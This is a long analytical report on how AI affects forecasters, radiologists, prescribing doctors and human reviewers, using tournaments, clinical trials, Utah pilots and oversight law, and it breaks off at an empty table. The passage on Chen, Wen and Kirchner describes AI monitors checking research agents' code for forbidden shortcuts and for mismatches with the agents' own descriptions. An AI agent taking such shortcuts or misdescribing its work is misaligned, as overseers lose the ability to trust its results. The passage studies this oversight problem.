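The summer lead of 0.26 points is a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93.5 per cent of the time. But a tie in one season does not prove that the teams are exactly equal. In spring, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a lead of almost 5 points for the professionals to a lead of more than 2 points for the bots.

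Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every bot in summer, compared with nine in spring. Adding more bots to the team did not help, because the weaker ones made its forecasts worse. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

AI did better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots. An AI system from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup on 20 August, including first. In November, Alexander (2026) cited the Cup in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* as one of the contests in which AI now equals or beats the best people. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, regards such tournaments as closer to exhibitions than to strict tests. The winner of a contest with many entrants is likely to have been lucky as well as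 skilful, so Wilson's comparison of teams is better evidence of typical performance.

### The dispute over superforecasters

Superforecasters are people researchers identified by their unusually accurate forecasts. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on its benchmark. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms. Some of these questions are about one-off political and economic events, which AI cannot forecast simply by extending a long series of data.

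However, the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It compared them with newer AI forecasts using a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time, and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that AI has caught up. Its *Not So Fast* reports that language models have not matched superforecasters in the company's client work, but admits that the sample is small. In one example, superforecasters hardly changed their predictions about the US Federal Reserve after prominent news, and turned out to be right. The paper argues that an AI system relying on market prices would have moved with the market. That could be a real weakness, but one example chosen by a company with a commercial interest is much weaker evidence than a tournament. The company also cites large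 leads for Metaculus's professionals, but these had disappeared by spring 2026.

### Whether people narrowed the gap

Shin's group judged every move with the same program, and Go professionals narrowed the gap between themselves and that program. This does not mean they were catching up with the best AI, which could improve at the same time. The study also stops in 2021, when most professionals had been learning from superior programs for only a few years.

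In forecasting, the gap closed because the bots got better. Head-to-head scores measure only the difference between the teams, so they cannot show whether the professionals also improved. According to de Neufville, top forecasters already use AI to find information and support their analysis. If the professionals in these tournaments did so, the results partly compare people assisted by AI with AI alone, and the people themselves may contribute less than the scores suggest.

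People also contribute by building the bots. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which use a standard prompt. The best of them placed second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but only 18th out of 173 in spring 2026, behind bots with more elaborate research methods. Human design may have become more valuable, though many of the leading bots also used newer language models. The advantage may be brief, since Alexander estimates that general models are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

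De Neufville used to think AI would struggle at forecasting because it lacked people's feel for how events usually turn out. He now thinks forecasters often relied on this feel because a full analysis would have taken too long. An AI system can do in half an hour research that he says would take him a week, so it has less need for that shortcut.

So matching AI's accuracy would not protect forecasters' jobs either. Alexander reports that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A client who can get an equally accurate answer from AI for much less money has little reason to hire them, even if they forecast better than they did five years ago.

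People may keep an advantage on questions that tournaments have tested less, such as conditional forecasts of how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Clients must also decide which questions matter and what to do with the answers. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb would call forecasting prediction, and deciding these things is closer to what they call judgement. But clients can make these decisions without employing a forecaster.

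## Doctors who check medical AI

American hospitals have less freedom to switch to AI than forecasters' clients, who can do so as soon as it is accurate enough. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, and radiology became a famous test of whether AI would replace professionals. The United States now has more radiologists than it did then.

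### Hinton's advice and the decade that followed

Hinton told a conference in Toronto that it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. The New Republic quotes him adding that it might take ten. The economist Gans, who was there, separates this prediction from his advice about training radiologists. Even if AI had learned to read every scan better than a person, hospitals might still have needed new radiologists to do other work or sign the reports. Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he expected radiologists to work alongside AI.

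The first four rows of the table come from Quiroz-Gutierrez. The last row, a government projection, comes from CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

| US radiologists | Figure |
|---|---|
| Number in practice | Up about 10 per cent in ten years |
| Average pay | $571,000 in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year |
| Job postings | 7,469 in May 2026, including 1,470 open for more than 60 days |
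| Caseload | Up 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025 |
| Projected employment, 2024–2034 | Up 5 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations |

The number of practicing radiologists is weak evidence on its own because it can be slow to reflect a decline, as the number of farm horses was. But radiologists' pay is still rising and employers are struggling to fill posts, so demand for new radiologists looks strong. The vacancy count comes from a recruitment platform and covers a single month, so it cannot show a trend.

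Other imaging jobs are also hard to fill. In *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, Jones (2026) puts the shortage of imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area at 600. Technologists operate the scanners but do not interpret the results, so the shortage tells us more about demand for scans than about limits on AI's ability to read them.

Slow training adds to the shortage of radiologists, since a residency often lasts five or six years. Hinton's prediction may also have contributed slightly. A doctor in training wrote in The New Republic about knowing a few people who chose other careers because of such forecasts.

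### Why hospitals still hire radiologists

Growing demand is the best-supported explanation for the rise in numbers. Americans are getting older, more of them have health insurance, and AI tools have made imaging cheaper and faster. Cheaper cloth similarly created more work for weavers, but nobody has measured how much of the growth in scans AI caused.

If the number of scans grows by 25 per cent and AI cuts the time for each by a fraction t, total reading time changes by a factor of

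1.25 × (1 − t).

If the number of scans rises by 25 per cent, hospitals will need less of radiologists' time only if AI cuts the reading time per scan by more than 20 per cent. The start-up Rad AI, which drafts the conclusions of reports, aims to save radiologists close to an hour a shift. That is about 11 per cent of a nine-hour shift, so total reading time would still rise by about 11 per cent.

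Some tools save much more time on particular scans. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) describes one at the Mayo Clinic that saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image. But Curtis Langlotz of Stanford says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because they must work out which of the findings are false.

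Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and perform procedures. The economist Christoph Herpfer argues that when AI speeds up reading, they spend more time on these tasks. That is plausible for consultations, but a shrinking share of radiologists perform procedures. Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026) reports that the share who perform none rose from a third in 2008 to half in 2023. If hospitals can give procedures to a few specialists, this work does little to protect the jobs of radiologists who mainly read scans.

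The evidence on liability is more limited. It is unclear who would be liable for a diagnosis that an AI system missed, and hospitals may prefer to have a doctor responsible. But governments can settle the question by making the AI company liable, as Utah has done for one prescribing system.

The payment rule has a more definite effect because it applies however accurate the AI is. It explains why a radiologist must sign, but it sets no minimum time for a reading, so it doesn't explain why hospitals want more radiologists. Regulators could also drop it, as they dropped the weight rule that once required flight engineers.

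### The Swedish mammography trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram (a breast X-ray). A trial tested whether AI could make one of them unnecessary in most cases. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, which covers 105,934 women randomly assigned to standard screening or screening with AI.

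In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped radiologists spot suspicious areas.

| Result | Screening with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5 per cent | 73.8 per cent |
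| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5 per cent | 98.5 per cent |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The researchers had decided in advance to treat AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out a 20 per cent increase, so it passed narrowly.

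The rise in detection was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it needs careful reading. The share detected at screening is

cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers).

The table implies that radiologists found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women at screening with AI and 5.0 without it. That is about 1.4 more per 1,000, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Many of the extra cancers would probably have been found in a later round, and some might never have caused harm. Finding a dangerous cancer a round earlier can still matter a great deal, and the gain appeared only for invasive cancers, which have spread into surrounding tissue.

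ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that an earlier analysis found AI support cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. If standard screening takes two readings per mammogram, that cut leaves an average of 1.12. Ignoring extra readings for disputed cases, about 88 per cent of mammograms would then have had one reader and 12 per cent two.

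The trial removed nearly half the human readings, but a radiologist still read every mammogram. A hospital that adopted the method could handle growing demand with the same staff or employ fewer people to read mammograms. Hospitals in the United States have less to gain because usually only one radiologist reads each screening mammogram there.

### Whether a doctor's check makes the answer better

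The trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it cannot show how much the remaining radiologist contributed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 study of 115,973 screening cases, compared the results of AI alone with those of human readers. AI detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader. It would also have recalled 6.5 per cent of women for more tests, compared with 5.5 per cent for the first reader, which is between five and six extra recalls for each extra cancer detected.

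AI was more sensitive than the readers' joint decision too. Its specificity, the share of healthy women it correctly cleared, was within the margin the researchers had set. On these figures, a radiologist's check would be more useful for preventing needless recalls than for finding cancers the AI had missed. The check could also do harm if the radiologist dismissed a real cancer.

Whether checking helps overall depends on both kinds of intervention. Suppose that AI is wrong in a fraction e of cases, and a doctor corrects a fraction c of its errors but wrongly overrules a fraction f of its correct answers. The error rate after the check is

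e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f.

If AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the doctor corrects half its errors, the check improves accuracy as long as the doctor overrules fewer than about 5.6 per cent of correct answers. If AI is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, that limit falls to about 1 per cent. As with pilots, better automation can therefore turn a useful check into a harmful one, even if the doctor's skills have not declined. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they seldom are in medicine.

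Doctors may also change their standards when AI advises them. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes a study in which pairs of radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. They found 284 of the 379 cancers with AI and 307 without it. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found unaided and found only 16 they had missed. But false alarms fell from 124 to 53, so the radiologists had become more cautious about calling a mammogram suspicious. The AI's settings suited ordinary screening, in which cancer is rare, and may have led the radiologists to return towards their usual standard. The Swedish trial is better evidence about screening because it took place in a real programme, where detection rose without extra false alarms.

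A suggestion can help a doctor when it is correct but mislead even an expert when it is wrong. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The most experienced correctly assessed 82 per cent of mammograms when the suggestion was correct, but fewer than half when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were about 80 and 20 per cent.

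Evidence from outside imaging gives little support to the idea that a doctor's check always improves on AI alone. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025), 92 doctors answered questions about how they would manage patients described in written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources, but no better than GPT-4 alone. Written cases leave out examining and talking to a patient, when a doctor may notice things the AI never receives. However, current models are much stronger than GPT-4.

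### Doctors' skills without AI

A doctor who uses AI every day may become worse at working without it, as pilots can lose manual flying skills. The clearest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined procedures done without AI at four Polish centres, by 19 experienced doctors, before and after the centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the change and 22.4 per cent after it.

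The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop. If AI did cause it, it did so within months and in doctors who had learned the procedure without AI. Even then, care may not be worse overall, because the review *Augmentation or erosion?* counts colonoscopy among the tasks for which randomised trials give the strongest evidence that AI helps. Patients would be worse off when the system was unavailable or missed something the doctor would once have seen.

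New doctors may never acquire the skill. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argues that people can safely delegate a task only if they understand it well enough to recognise the machine's errors. Hospitals could make trainees read scans before seeing the AI's answer, but this would use up some of the time that AI saves. Screening also offers little practice in recognising cancer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists reading hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer.

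### AI prescriptions in Utah

Utah has gone further than the Swedish trial by planning from the start to let AI make most decisions alone. On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which AI prescribes acne treatments to adults, based on photographs of their faces and their answers to medical questions. The AI can choose only from topical treatments that the programme has approved in advance, and it does not treat severe acne.

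Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For patients 101 to 500, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the middle stage as covering 500 patients, which could mean that sampling starts after 600 patients, but this hardly affects the shares at high volumes.

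The size of the weekly sample determines how much a physician will see, and neither account gives it. If the sample is a fraction s of later decisions and each of N patients receives one prescription, the share that a physician sees is

s + 500 × (1 − s) / N, for N of at least 500.

The table uses two assumed sample sizes. The larger matches the sample of roughly 10 per cent planned for an earlier Utah pilot by the company Doctronic, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

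| Patients | Approved by a physician in advance | Seen by a physician at any time, 10 per cent sample | Seen at any time, 2 per cent sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 500 | 20 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 1,000 | 10 per cent | 55 per cent | 51 per cent |
| 10,000 | 1 per cent | 14.5 per cent | 6.9 per cent |
| 100,000 | 0.1 per cent | 10.5 per cent | 2.5 per cent |

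If the physician checks a fixed number of prescriptions each week instead of a percentage, the share checked falls as the service grows. Checking the first 500, plus 50 a week for 50 weeks, would cover 3 per cent of 100,000 prescriptions.

A physician who reviews only a sample will also miss most of the prescriptions a clinician would question. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the AI's recommendations in real cases. If they would disagree with 4 per cent, about 4,000 of every 100,000 patients would receive a prescription that a clinician would have questioned. A 10 per cent sample would catch roughly 400 of those. Sampling could still reveal a general fault in the system. If 1 per cent of prescriptions were unsafe, a random sample of 50 would include at least one about 40 per cent of the time, and a sample of 300 about 95 per cent of the time. That may be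 enough for a mild skin treatment, but it would be much less reassuring for a drug that can kill.

In Doctronic's pilot, an AI can renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals as they happen and the next 1,000 afterwards, though Dinsmore describes the first limit as 250 renewals for each class of drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors were still involved throughout the first five months, whereas Fortune (2026) reported in January that the system needed no doctor and that physicians' groups objected.

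In those months the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases. The first physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, and a second physician reviewed the rest. At least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate for 97 per cent of the recommendations, so the second physician agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of the cases that physician reviewed.

If the second physician was always right, the AI made an unsafe recommendation 3 per cent of the time. The first physician stopped all of these but also held up another 6 per cent that were fine. The check therefore caused more errors than it prevented. But the first physician had only asked for more information, and a short delay usually matters less than an unsafe renewal, so the check may still have been worthwhile. The sample was small, and the physicians reported the data themselves.

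State-level legal obstacles have proved negotiable. Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring its system and forbids it to disclaim liability for harm caused by the AI's output. Federal law could still stop such schemes. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state cannot waive federal requirements, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs US Food and Drug Administration approval.

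### Which medical roles are likely to last

Medicine has both lasting and transitional roles. Radiologists have a good chance of remaining numerous for years, because demand for scans is growing, the job includes more than reading them, and American insurers require a physician. The second reader of routine mammograms is much less secure, since Swedish screening did at least as well when most mammograms had no second reader. If a similar trial left low-risk mammograms to AI alone and the results held up, the first reader would become less secure too, and employment would depend more on consultations, difficult cases and the insurers' requirement.

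In Utah, doctors' role in approving individual prescriptions is meant to be temporary. After 100 patients, Nolla's physicians no longer approve each prescription in advance. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that two more pilots approved at the same time could also end in care or medicines without human review. Regulators may slow the change if patients come to harm.

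Some of the remaining work is human judgement more than routine checking. Doctors can decide which treatments the AI may offer, which patients it must refer to a person and how many errors are acceptable. In another Utah pilot, by Legion Health, cases with signs of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy go straight to a clinician, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. These decisions are very influential, but a few doctors can make them for a system that treats 100,000 patients.

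## Human review of AI work in firms, research and law

Utah's medical pilots set a schedule for how much of the AI's work a doctor must check. Most firms that use AI to write code, reports or contracts can decide for themselves how much to check. Some economists expect checking to become the main work firms still need people to do, because AI can produce far more than anyone has time to read. Human oversight would then have a lasting place in the economy, provided firms pay for it and people can do it well.

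### Why checking could become scarce

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result, which means finding out whether it is sound and does what people wanted, falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. The gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. The paper uses these two costs to divide work into four zones.

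| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The theory may explain which AI products spread first. People can judge a chat reply, a picture or a few lines of code in seconds, but a reviewer might need days to find a flaw in an AI agent's work on a long project.

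Checking also limits how much money AI saves. Margondai and colleagues point out that the popular claim that AI does professional tasks about a hundred times faster and more cheaply than people is based only on the cost of running the model. It leaves out the work of specifying the task, checking the result and fitting it into a larger project. Suppose a consultant needs ten hours to write a report. An AI system writes it for almost nothing, but a person needs two hours to check it. The firm saves 80 per cent of the labour, and making the AI cheaper would save almost no more money.

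All the remaining labour in this example is checking, but much less labour is needed than before, so a task can be the bottleneck in production and still employ few people. The firm would have to sell five times as many reports to keep the same number of people. Demand for cloth grew far more than fivefold when weaving became cheap, but demand for consultants' reports might not grow that much.

Catalini and his co-authors also use their model to dispute Restrepo's conclusion that an economy could keep growing without human labour. AI agents may meet every target that a firm measures and still fail to deliver what people wanted. Measured output would then rise faster than its real value, which they call a "hollow economy".

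### Three roles for people, and what threatens them

Catalini and colleagues expect people to keep three roles. The first is to verify high-stakes AI work and accept legal and financial responsibility if it fails. The second is to settle conflicts between aims that no formula can rank, such as whether a hospital should cut waiting times or offer more rare treatments. The third is to work on problems so new that no useful data exist.

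They call all three precarious. Verifiers usually learn their trade by doing routine junior work, which AI takes over first. Catalini's group calls this the "missing junior loop" and cites a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found a 16 per cent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaced work instead of assisting with it. Telephone companies likewise kept experienced operators and hired fewer beginners. But a fall in junior hiring does not prove that experts will run out, since people may learn in other ways, such as the practice on AI-generated cases that Catalini's group suggests.

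Experts can also help make themselves unnecessary, which the paper calls the "codifier's curse". A lawyer who corrects a thousand AI-written contracts leaves a detailed record of what she looks for, and a developer can train the next system on it. She may be better off accepting the work even if it reduces later demand for lawyers.

Human work on new problems will shrink if AI gets better at simulating situations nobody has met before. Deciding between conflicting aims looks safer from automation, because it depends partly on whose wishes ought to count. But Catalini and his co-authors expect AI agents to take over some of the judgement that Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb treat as the human contribution.

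The forecast holds only if checking remains slow, but the paper describes tools that could speed it up by condensing an agent's actions into a form an expert can review quickly. Margondai and colleagues find that the shift from producing work to checking it has so far appeared in experiments but barely in labour-market data.

### When firms skip the check or automate it

A check can be useful to society without being worth its cost to the firm. In a simple calculation, a firm gains from a check if

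e × c × D × s > v,

where e is the chance of a serious error, c is the chance that the reviewer catches it, D is the damage it would do, s is the share of the damage that the firm would bear, and v is the cost of the check.

Suppose 2 per cent of jobs contain an error that would do $50,000 of damage, and a reviewer catches half of these errors. Each check then prevents $500 of damage on average. If a check costs $200, a firm that bears all the damage will pay for it. A firm that bears only 30 per cent of the damage saves $150 per check, so it will not pay. If better AI reduces the error rate to 0.5 per cent, each check prevents only $125 of damage, and even a firm that bears all the damage has no financial reason to keep checking.

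Catalini and colleagues worry most about harm to other people, and they want liability rules that make firms pay for it. Such rules would preserve some checking but would not require a person to do it.

Some AI research already relies on automated checking. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent ways of training small language models to behave better. Before each attempt, one AI monitor checked the agent's code for forbidden shortcuts, and another compared the code with the agent's description of it. A separate program then scored the trained model. The agents produced far more methods than people could have rerun to check them. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the study's human researchers cost $150 an hour. If an AI reviewer costs about as much as one of these agents, a human reviewer must add nearly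 forty times as much value per hour to be worth hiring.

Catalini and colleagues object that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the two systems may have the same blind spots. Suppose an AI system makes a serious error in 5 per cent of jobs. If an AI checker misses one in ten of these errors, whatever their kind, 0.5 per cent of jobs go out with a serious error. But if neither system can recognise half of the errors, and the checker misses one in ten of the rest, the figure is 2.75 per cent. A firm that tested its checker only on familiar errors would still expect 0.5 per cent.

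This is a good reason to want an independent check, but the checker need not be human. A firm could use models from different developers, or run tests that do not rely on a model to judge the work. People also share blind spots. Human reviewers are most useful where no reliable test exists and different AI systems tend to make the same mistake.

Automated tests and scanners checked software code long before AI wrote much of it. Good public figures on how much AI-written code people still read, and what they catch, are hard to find. Gan and Gan cite 2026 interviews in which developers described overseeing AI agents as a mix of planning, monitoring and review. The interviews also showed that agent-written code can be hard to check. Automated scanners do not fully solve this problem, because code can compile even when a scanner has failed to analyse it, and a firm could then keep releasing software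 without one of its usual checks.

### Why reviewers lose practice

A firm might keep human reviewers in reserve for such failures. But as with pilots, better automation gives employers less reason to pay for practice. Gan and Gan's model of this rests on the condition

∂²m / ∂K ∂G > 0,

where m is the chance of missing an error while the automated checker works, K is the reviewers' skill and G is the precision of the checker. In words, extra skill prevents fewer errors when the checker is better. For example, a training course might reduce missed errors from 20 to 15 per cent alongside a poor checker, but only from 3 to 2 per cent alongside a good one. The course costs the same in both cases, so the firm with the good checker is less likely to pay for it.

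The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and accept it because it lowers their expected costs. If the checker then fails, they can restart training, but training takes time to have an effect. If that delay is four months and reviewers lose 10 per cent of their skill each month, a firm must begin with about 37 per cent more skill than the minimum it needs during the failure.

Reviewers can also become more suspicious while the checker is down. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the least practised reviewers at first catch 50.6 per cent of errors if they accept a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent at a rate of 5 per cent. They also reject four times as much good work, which a firm may tolerate for a few days but not for months.

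The model assumes that human skill and the automated checker largely substitute for each other. Some tools instead make an expert's interpretation more valuable, and a firm that uses them would have more reason to keep its experts in practice.

### Can AI judge which research is worth doing?

Experienced reviewers are already scarce in some parts of research. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose by 59.8 per cent. The number of reviewers more than doubled in the first year of a rule requiring authors to review, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, grew by only 31.9 per cent. Gan and Gan calculate that each area chair's load rose from 11.6 submissions to 14.1.

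AI could relieve this shortage if it could tell good research from bad. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. An AI model wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals that the researchers scored confidently and at least two points apart.

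The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers in 60 per cent of pairs. Baig and his co-authors estimate that another experienced researcher would agree 77 per cent of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points. The best model's result is therefore hard to distinguish from guessing, which would produce 50 per cent agreement, but its 17-point gap from the human estimate is larger than the margin of error.

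Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance even though they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The researchers' judgements were not a very reliable standard either. Estimated agreement among them was only 53 per cent before discussion. It rose to 77 per cent after they had talked and Baig and his co-authors had removed the less confident judgements and the close calls, so human judgement on an ordinary pair of proposals is probably less reliable than the headline figure suggests.

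Some of the models' weakness may also be easy to correct. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. The figures imply that it agreed on only about 4 of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question, far fewer than guessing would. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models judging such pairs pay too much attention to how closely each proposal answers the question. A consistent bias like this is easier to train away than a general lack of judgement.

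*IdeaTaste* (2026) also found AI behind people, using a different standard. AI agents read the research literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computing. The benchmark compared these with the papers that researchers in the same areas published in 2026. The proposals fell well short of matching the papers. The agents were better at finding the directions researchers would pursue than at turning these into concrete approaches. But a proposal that nobody pursued could still have been good, so this test partly measures how well AI predicts researchers' habits.

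AI does much better when experiments show quickly what works. In the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, agents worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and flattery. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one behaviour, covering seven of the ten in total. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents on a problem for that long cost about $130 in model fees, less than an hour of a researcher's time, though computing for the experiments cost extra.

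The contest was uneven, because the agents could learn from each result and try again, while the researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky results. These advantages are less likely to explain another result in the study. Thirty new runs that started from the researchers' ideas did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

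In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) removed the first of these problems by letting people and AI models learn from their experiments under the same limits. The people and models designed experiments for eight AI research problems, and the same AI coding agent carried them out. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt set the standard. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it could reach in about 17 hours of computing a result that took them 40. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

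Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and results that are easy to verify, which probably explains most of the contrast with *TASTE*. Unlike a reviewer choosing between two proposals for a five-year project, an agent that can run an experiment and read the score does not need to know in advance which idea is best.

People still decided what counted as success in these studies. Chen, Wen and Kirchner propose that people should choose or build the tests, agents should search for methods, and people should refine the best ones. Anthropic acknowledges that such tests are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use, and that the researchers did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training. A badly chosen test would lead the agents to solve the wrong problem, so whoever chooses it has a great deal of influence. But choosing and building tests takes few people.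 Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each of their eight problems took about 30 hours to design and build, and they used them to evaluate 20 models.

### Oversight as a legal duty

A law can keep people in oversight roles even when a firm would prefer not to pay for them. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed it. According to the National Law Review, it will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Leaseurope, a leasing industry trade association, gives the date for high-risk AI built into products as 2 August 2028.

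The delay has not satisfied critics who think the Act requires too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. The duty of human oversight remains, but it does not yet require firms to fill any oversight jobs.

Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan note that the Act does not specify how these people should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could manage without an automated tool they normally rely on.

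Awareness of automation bias, which Article 14 also calls for, may do little to prevent it. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, cited by Gan and Gan, found that people using imperfect decision aids missed problems the aid had failed to flag and followed its wrong advice. Experts made the same errors, and neither training nor instructions prevented them.

### Green's critique and the best reply

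Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green found that people largely cannot provide the oversight described in these policies. He also argued that the policies make matters worse by giving faulty algorithms an appearance of safety. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who signs off on each decision, and can blame that official when something goes wrong.

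Green proposed that a government agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public and its representatives could then review the case before the agency went ahead.

A law can require overseers to prove their ability, as the rules for American nuclear reactors do. An operator keeps an active licence only by working at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, and must pass an operating test every year. An operator who works too few shifts must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. A similar rule for AI could require employers to insert known errors into the work that overseers review and count how many they catch, which would identify reviewers who simply agree with the AI.

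Overseers can also be useful without catching individual errors. A person refused a loan may need someone to hear an appeal, and someone must be able to suspend a system after a run of complaints. These tasks depend more on authority and time than on constant attention, so the evidence on automation bias applies less to them.

If this reply is right, human oversight is defensible in principle, but much of Green's case against policies that merely require a person to be involved remains valid. It is also unclear who will pay. Reactor operators are a small group in an industry where an accident could be catastrophic, while a bank or recruitment firm would bear the cost to guard against a much more ordinary risk. In Gan and Gan's illustration, a firm with the best automated checker would have to spend about 15 per cent more to ensure that its reviewers could always catch at least half the errors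 without the checker, and it would not choose to do so on its own.

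## What separated the roles that lasted from those that vanished

Nobody can yet know how long people will keep reviewing AI's work, but older roles have a longer record. The table measures how long each role lasted after a rival technology could do the main part of the job in ordinary commercial use. That starting date is open to argument. Busy offices got lifts that needed no operator in about 1950, but counting from the push-button house lift of 1900 would make the lift operator's job look fifty years more durable.

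| Role | How long it lasted after the rival became workable | Does it still exist? | Numbers | Share of the work | Say over outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
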